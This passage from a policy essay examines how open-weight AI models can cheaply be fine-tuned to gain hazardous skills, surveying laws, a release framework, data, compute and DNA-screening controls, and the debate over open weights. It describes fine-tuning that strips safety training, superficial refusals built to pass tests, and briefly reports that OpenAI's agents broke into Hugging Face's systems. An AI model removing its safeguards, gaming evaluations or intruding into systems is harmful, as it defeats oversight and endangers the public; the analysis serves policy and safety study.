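Under the European rules, someone who modifies a model with training below the threshold doesn't take on a provider's duties. SB 1047 would have treated such a model as a "derivative" of the original and required the original developer to take reasonable care to prevent derivatives from posing unreasonable risks of critical harm.

The original developer would also have had to explain how its tests accounted for the possibility that others would modify the model after training. In effect, the developer would have been responsible for skills that others could teach the model cheaply, and anyone who did very expensive fine-tuning would have been responsible for the results. That division makes some sense, because the original developer can test for cheap additions before release but can't reasonably foresee everything that someone might add by spending $60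 million.

Critics objected that the developer of an open-weight model can't control what strangers do with it. This is a serious objection to making developers pay for every misuse, but a weaker one to testing, because a company can spend the same $3,700 on fine-tuning that a stranger might and see the result.

In his veto message, Newsom argued that the bill focused on the largest and most expensive models, and that smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. This criticism applied to models trained from scratch, but less to small fine-tuning runs on a covered model, which remained the original developer's responsibility.

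### American laws in force

The United States once had a federal definition that included teachability. The definition, in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, covered models that performed well at certain dangerous tasks or could easily be modified to do so. One example was making it much easier for non-experts to develop biological weapons. The order didn't define "easily". Its reporting threshold was $10^{26}$ training operations, or $10^{23}$ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The lower threshold reflected the fact that a model's subject can matter more than its size.

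President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. Earlier that month, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a second draft of its guidance on misuse of such models. It advises developers to identify who might misuse a model and to consider their resources and how they might modify it. The guidance is voluntary and sets no training budget.

California then passed SB 53, which is narrower than SB 1047 and took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. A developer of such a model whose annual revenue is above $500 million must publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses catastrophic risks. It can be fined up to $1 million for each violation.

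Zhang observes that SB 53 and the EU's Act have so far mostly enforced transparency instead of prescribing particular technical measures. SB 53 doesn't require a developer to fine-tune its model as a test. But if a company's published framework says it will do so before releasing weights, skipping the test could break the law. The law therefore gives some force to companies' own policies, including vague ones. A company can still change its framework if it publishes the new version with an explanation.

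SB 53 is stricter than most marginal-risk tests because it lets a developer disregard the risk from information that is already public in a similar form only if the source isn't another foundation model. A company therefore can't use this exception by pointing out that a rival's open-weight model gives the same answers. If applied consistently, this rule would avoid the problem of small increases in risk adding up over successive releases.

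SB 53 is less clear about people who modify a model. Its operation count includes any fine-tuning that a developer applies to an earlier model, so METR's start-up could arguably become a frontier developer by retraining a model that was already above $10^{26}$ operations. Even if it did, a start-up with revenue below $500 million would not have to publish a framework.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law. It takes effect in January 2027. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would also have counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model itself if the computing cost more than $5 million. That provision addressed the fact that a developer can acquire advanced skills without a huge training run of its own. But the $5 million threshold would still have been far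 too high to cover a group that bought 500,000 training examples for $25,000.

### A framework written for open weights

Few of these policies and laws were designed mainly for open-weight models. In November 2026, Tse and colleagues tried to address this with their framework for Concordia AI and Z.AI. They advise developers to judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced attacker could get from it through fine-tuning, not by its performance as released. They say worst-case tests with adversarial fine-tuning are necessary before release.

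The developer then uses the results to decide whether and how to release the model. A model belongs in the green zone, where the developer can publish the weights, only if the remaining risk is broadly acceptable for modified versions as well as the original. In the yellow zone, the developer should restrict access or release the model in stages. In the red zone, it should suspend the release. Tse and colleagues give the example of Z.AI's own GLM-5.3. Z.AI released it first to vetted security partners, then to a wider group through a programming interface, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

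This standard is clearer about testing than the company policies above, but its choice of attacker is a problem. A well-resourced attacker, as defined here, roughly matches the developer and could probably build a similar model from scratch. If developers applied the standard literally, nearly every strong model would fail, so they would have to rely heavily on comparisons with what attackers can already get.

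The framework allows for those comparisons by basing the amount of testing on how capable a model is relative to the leading closed models. A model that surpasses them needs the most intensive testing and an outside audit, while a model well below them needs only simplified evaluation. This would keep costs down for small developers. But as the leading models improve, a model well below them could still be good enough to help someone make a weapon. The periodic reviews that Tse and colleagues recommend would catch this only if reviewers also looked at absolute capability.

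Tse and colleagues also want thresholds to reflect a society's ability to withstand harm, for example through checks on orders of synthetic DNA. That is sensible for a service offered in one country, but open weights can be downloaded anywhere, so their developer would have to consider countries with weak protections as well as its own.

The framework does not settle who is responsible for later changes. It cites guidance from TC260, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, that encourages model providers and open-source communities to develop shared rules, specify prohibited uses and tell users about their responsibilities. China's binding 2023 rules on generative AI apply to both open and closed models. Özcan and colleagues found that these rules focused mostly on matters such as content control and intellectual property, and less on the particular risks of advanced AI.

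### How often developers run these tests

Few developers of open-weight models have reported the kind of testing that is necessary under the framework. Casper and colleagues found that most technical reports on leading open-weight models don't mention tests of the effects of tampering. They knew of only one such model, gpt-oss, with published results from adversarial fine-tuning before release.

In a RAND review of 37 model families, Paskov and colleagues found only one that met all four of their proposed practices. They argue that existing practices were designed largely for closed models. Developers may have run some tests without publishing them, so the findings are better evidence of what developers disclosed than of what they tested. Unpublished tests are still of little use to anyone deciding whether to trust a release.

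Without common standards, a developer can also make a model look safer than it is. Casper and colleagues warn that developers have an incentive to add superficial safeguards that perform well in ordinary tests. A company could train its model to refuse every dangerous question and report an excellent score, even though training it further on a few hundred examples would remove the refusals.

A stricter requirement is hard to write because researchers haven't agreed on how to do the test. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that assessing the worst-case risk of an open-weight model requires malicious fine-tuning, but that it remains unclear how to estimate that worst case rigorously. If a law only demanded a worst-case test, companies and regulators would argue about data, attackers and methods. A law could still require a modest minimum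 test with a published budget, which would be useful even if it missed some attacks.

### When nobody tests the modified version

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that people can turn a model that passed its evaluation into versions that would have failed, and that no mechanism exists for evaluating those versions before people use them. This gap grows as people modify those versions further.

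Suppose METR's start-up retrains an open-weight model for drug research, and a second company then combines that model with one trained for laboratory planning. Each company might stay far below every computing threshold, have no intention of adding a hazardous skill, and not know what the other had done. The developer of the original model would have tested only its own version. Casper and colleagues note that long supply chains like this, often spread across several countries, make it harder to determine who is accountable for harm.

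Modifiers can also remove safeguards by accident. Özcan and colleagues describe research in which well-meaning users weakened a model's safety training through fine-tuning, and standard tests often failed to detect it. It would be unfair to treat these users like someone who removed the safeguards on purpose, but if they publish the new weights, an attacker can use those weights just as easily.

Licences are a weak substitute for legal responsibility. A developer can forbid hazardous uses in a model's licence, but it usually can't see who is breaking the terms. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes even though the licence prohibited it. Tse and colleagues say that such restrictions often disappear when somebody uploads a modified version. The start-up's customers might therefore never see the conditions it had accepted.

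## Which controls follow if cheaply taught skills count?

An attacker who ignores a model's licence still needs its weights, suitable training data and a computer to train on. Making a biological weapon also takes physical materials and somewhere to work. Governments and companies could restrict any of these. A restriction works best on whatever the attacker would find hardest to get, as long as it has no cheap substitute.

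Suppose a group pays $50,000 for 500 expert-written examples and $258 for the computing to train on them. A rule that made computing ten times as expensive would add $2,322, less than 5% of the total. Doubling the price of the examples would add $50,000. But if an AI model would write 500 equally good examples at $50 per million tokens, the group could get them for $25, whatever experts charged.

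### Weights

Withholding the weights is the most thorough of these controls, because outsiders can then retrain the model only through a fine-tuning service, if there is one. A developer can also release a model in stages. Özcan and colleagues propose tiers in which a model becomes more open only as evidence of its safety accumulates. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) describes a similar proposal by NTI, an American non-profit, to base access to biological AI tools on how risky each tool is.

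The developer can reverse the early stages but not the last one. Suppose a model needs 8,000 examples to reach the danger threshold, and small groups can produce only 500. It looks safe to publish. But if better training methods halve the number needed every eight months, it will fall to 500 after

$$8 \times \log_2\left(\frac{8{,}000}{500}\right) = 32 \text{ months}.$$

A developer that wants to publish has to decide now whether attackers will still have a use for the model in 32 months.

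Nobody knows how quickly the cost of teaching the model halves, which is another reason to go slowly. If the developer offered the model only on its own servers for a year, it would see how much that cost had fallen. It would then have better evidence for its guesses about later years.

GovAI makes a similar point about biological models, advising developers to ask whether their safeguards will still work as coding agents improve. Few developers even test whether their models are safe today. GovAI reports that over 100 researchers have endorsed safety tests before open-weight releases, but that developers have run them on fewer than 2.5% of biological models.

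Safeguards that survived retraining would make many of these controls unnecessary. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra calls such safeguards the ideal but says it is unclear whether anyone will ever achieve them.

### Data

Data is often the hardest input to get, so it is a natural target for controls. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), with stricter access at each higher level.

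| Level | Kind of data | Main access condition |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Nearly all biological data | None |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with logs of use |
| BDL-2 | Traits such as host range, in viruses that could cause animal pandemics | Verified identity |
| BDL-3 | Traits such as transmissibility, in viruses likely to infect humans | Approval of the intended use |
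| BDL-4 | Variants of potential pandemic viruses that are more dangerous than the natural ones | Screening in advance |

At the top two levels, scientists would work in trusted research environments, which are secure computer systems where they can run code on the data but take out only checked results. They could train a model there, but if they trained it on highly hazardous data, they couldn't take out its weights. Health researchers already use such systems, including OpenSAFELY in England, but not for large AI training runs.

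Bloomfield and colleagues argue that data controls could make it safer to publish model weights. If attackers can't get the data they need for fine-tuning, there is less reason to withhold the model from everyone else. Data controls could therefore partly replace controls on weights, with much less burden on people who use open models for ordinary work.

How much restricting data would achieve depends on whether models need that data. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that what a model can do is closely related to the information in its training data, and that measurements of how viruses behave are especially important. They acknowledge that some models already predict viral fitness from genetic sequences alone. Retraining Evo 2 on viral sequences produced only weak predictions about mutations, which mildly supports their assumption. If a larger model did much better with the same sequences,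 restricting the measurements would achieve less.

The rules would cover only newly created data. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) points out that nobody can withdraw data already on the open web. The gap is large at BDL-1, because so many viral sequences are in public databases. GovAI's engineer and her coding agent used a public database to rebuild the dataset that Black and colleagues had withheld, and GovAI suggests that agents could also compile results scattered across the appendices of published papers.

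New laboratory measurements are easier to protect, but the framework covers only pathogen data. It wouldn't stop a biologist from writing 500 examples of protocol troubleshooting or a hacker from collecting puzzles.

Some of the burden would fall on researchers. Bloomfield and colleagues note that committees at the US National Institutes of Health can take months to decide who may use human genetic data, and that scientists complain of arbitrary decisions. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore want guaranteed deadlines, independent appeals and a new expert board to write clear rules for all scientists, not only those with government grants. They also want Congress to fund a shared research environment, since small laboratories couldn't afford their own.

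Fast access to data matters most in an outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) raises the question of how such controls would have worked in the pandemic's first days. Bloomfield and colleagues propose lifting the restrictions for pathogens causing a significant, ongoing outbreak. But officials would first have to decide that an outbreak is significant, and scientists may need the restricted data to help them decide. An automatic exemption for any newly detected human outbreak would reduce the delay, though it would also release some data that turned out to be hazardous.

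### Training access

A company that sells fine-tuning can check both the customer and the training data, but hazardous jobs are probably so rare that most of the jobs it flags will be harmless. Suppose a service receives 100,000 jobs a month, ten of them hazardous, and its filter catches 90% of hazardous jobs and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. The filter will flag nine hazardous jobs and about 1,000 harmless ones, so staff will have to review roughly 110 harmless jobs for each hazardous one.

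Checking who the customer is would help, because a vaccine laboratory and a terrorist could upload nearly identical data. An attacker could still split the data between several services or remove whatever would trigger the filter. But these checks are worth making for a closed model, since most outsiders can retrain it only through the service.

Companies that rent out chips are in a weaker position, because they may know only how many chips a customer uses and for how long. They wouldn't notice a supervised run that costs $258, but they might notice a long reinforcement learning run, which could need nearly 400 chips for two weeks. They could then ask the customer what it was for. Such checks would affect well-funded teams more than small groups, though a team that could afford its own chips would avoid them.

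Small groups can avoid both kinds of check by using their own hardware. The longest fine-tuning runs by O'Brien and colleagues took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, which a private buyer could own. *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable* argues that once somebody has downloaded a model's weights, no company can see what they do with them or refuse to help.

Developers of coding agents could also have them refuse to help with hazardous training, which could stop attackers who can't manage the training without an agent. GovAI wants developers to test whether their agents would help someone modify a biological model dangerously, and to build safeguards against it. It expects that distinguishing harmful requests from legitimate programming will take more work. Attackers could also get around this control by using an open-weight agent with its refusals removed.

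### Physical steps

Controls on physical materials have an advantage over all of these because they don't depend on an accurate estimate of how easily a model can be taught the skill. They apply after the attacker has learned what to do, so they work equally well whether a model already had the skill, somebody taught it the skill, or the attacker learned from a textbook.

The best-known example is DNA synthesis screening, in which companies that make genetic material for laboratories check each order for dangerous sequences and, ideally, check the customer too. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are among those who have asked Congress to make screening compulsory, according to the news site techyes.

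CSIS warns that a supplier that compares orders with a fixed list could miss a newly designed sequence, though it judges that designing novel organisms is still considerably beyond the most advanced AI systems. *Verifiable Audit Trails for AI-Enabled Biological Design Tools* (Berke, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) notes that suppliers can't easily tell whether someone designed a sequence for a safe purpose. It proposes that design software keep a tamper-evident record of how the user produced each sequence. The technology exists, but somebody would have to run the shared system and review the records, and some researchers would have more extra work than others.

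Hacking has no comparable step, because an attacker can do everything on a computer. Defenders have to find and fix vulnerabilities before attackers use them, or detect intrusions as they happen.

### RAND's nine measures

RAND (2026) proposed a strategy of nine measures against AI-enabled biological attacks. Three restrict access to dangerous information and AI tools, including through safeguards for open models. One expands screening of biological materials and the people who buy them. Two detect misuse by monitoring how people use AI models and by sharing warning signs between organisations. The other three aim to deter attacks through early warning, tracing attacks to their source and responding rapidly to outbreaks.

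Sharing warning signs between companies matters because an attacker can divide the work among them. Homeland Security Newswire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* describes attackers who use several AI models and buy from separate suppliers. Each company sees only ambiguous activity, and the pattern appears only when someone combines their records.

Open weights remove some of these layers. Suppose an attacker must get past a model provider, a fine-tuning service, a DNA supplier and the police, and each independently stops half of the attempts that reach it. Then one attempt in 16 succeeds. If the attacker retrains an open-weight model at home, only the supplier and the police remain, and one in four succeeds. Real layers aren't independent, since an attacker skilled enough to get past one is more likely to get past the others.

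RAND expects access controls to work best against individuals with few resources. A well-funded group or state may be able to get around them, so for those actors RAND puts more weight on raising their costs and their chance of getting caught. The table applies this reasoning to the other controls.

| Control | Input it limits | Attackers most affected | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged or restricted release | Weights | Those who can't build or steal a similar model | Another developer may publish one |
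| Tiered access to new biological data | Data | Those who can't repeat the experiments | Public data and expert-written examples stay available |
| Checks by fine-tuning services | Training access | Customers of closed models | No effect on downloaded weights |
| Checks by compute providers | Training access | Teams that need long rented runs | Small runs look ordinary or fit on private hardware |
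| DNA synthesis screening | Physical materials | Individuals and small groups | New designs may escape the lists, and hackers need no DNA |
| Monitoring, tracing and rapid response | Secrecy and the expected effect of an attack | Well-funded groups and some states | Companies and countries must cooperate |

RAND cautions that some of its measures will take years to build and that several lose their effectiveness if the United States acts alone. A developer that publishes weights today can't assume these measures will be in place when someone misuses the model.

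### The case for open weights

On 24 July 2026, after reports that some American officials were considering banning US companies from using Chinese open-weight models, a group of companies published an open letter defending open weights. Lichtenberg (2026) in *Fortune* reported 25 signatories that day, while PPC Land reported 77. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which hosts the letter, listed more than 270 by 3 August, including Google, Meta and OpenAI.

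The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they say prohibition is the wrong response. Open weights let a hospital or small company keep its data on its own machines and adapt a model without paying for the most expensive one. They also let outside researchers look for weaknesses. Hossain and colleagues could retrain 21 models to test the models' safeguards only because the developers had published the weights.

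A recent example supports their argument about defence. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, Hugging Face tried to use closed models in its investigation. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that the closed models' safeguards misclassified the work as an attack and blocked it, so the company used open-weight models instead. A provider could solve this by giving defenders a less restricted version, but only if it had vetted them before the emergency.

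Anthropic didn't sign the letter. In a reply the company published, its chief executive Dario Amodei agrees with much of the letter and opposes a ban, partly because terrorists are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. But he disagrees that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he worries that a capable model could help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a defence would take years.

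The balance may well differ between the two fields. A defender who finds a software flaw can often fix it within days, whereas a new vaccine has to reach millions of people. Both sides also have commercial interests. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and many of the signatories sell chips or cloud services, or build products on open weights.

Amodei wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. The signatories also support rigorous evaluation, but want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". For an open-weight model, that could mean waiting until the developer can no longer withdraw it. Malicious fine-tuning before release is a compromise, because it can demonstrate a dangerous capability before anyone is hurt.

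### If every capable model fails

Such tests could still lead to very broad restrictions, because almost any capable model will fail if the assumed budget is large enough. If every model that failed had to stay closed, there would be almost no capable open-weight models, and the benefits the signatories describe would be lost.

When a model fails the test, the right response depends on what data it took to make the model dangerous. If it took unpublished measurements, protecting those measurements might be enough, and the developer could still release the weights. If 500 examples that any competent biologist could write were enough, data controls would do little, and the case for withholding the weights would be much stronger.

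The choice of controls also depends on whether existing open-weight models reach the threshold as easily on the same budget. If they do, attackers can use them even if the new model stays closed, and DNA screening and outbreak response would reduce the risk more than keeping the new model closed would. Small increases could still add up over successive releases.

A mistaken decision to withhold weights is easier to correct than a mistaken release, because the developer can publish later. Users go without the weights in the meantime, and the signatories warn that premature restrictions could drive innovation overseas. If a foreign developer then published a comparable model, attackers would have it anyway. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to work, and thinks China might cooperate on preventing biological weapons attacks because it would be in its interest too.
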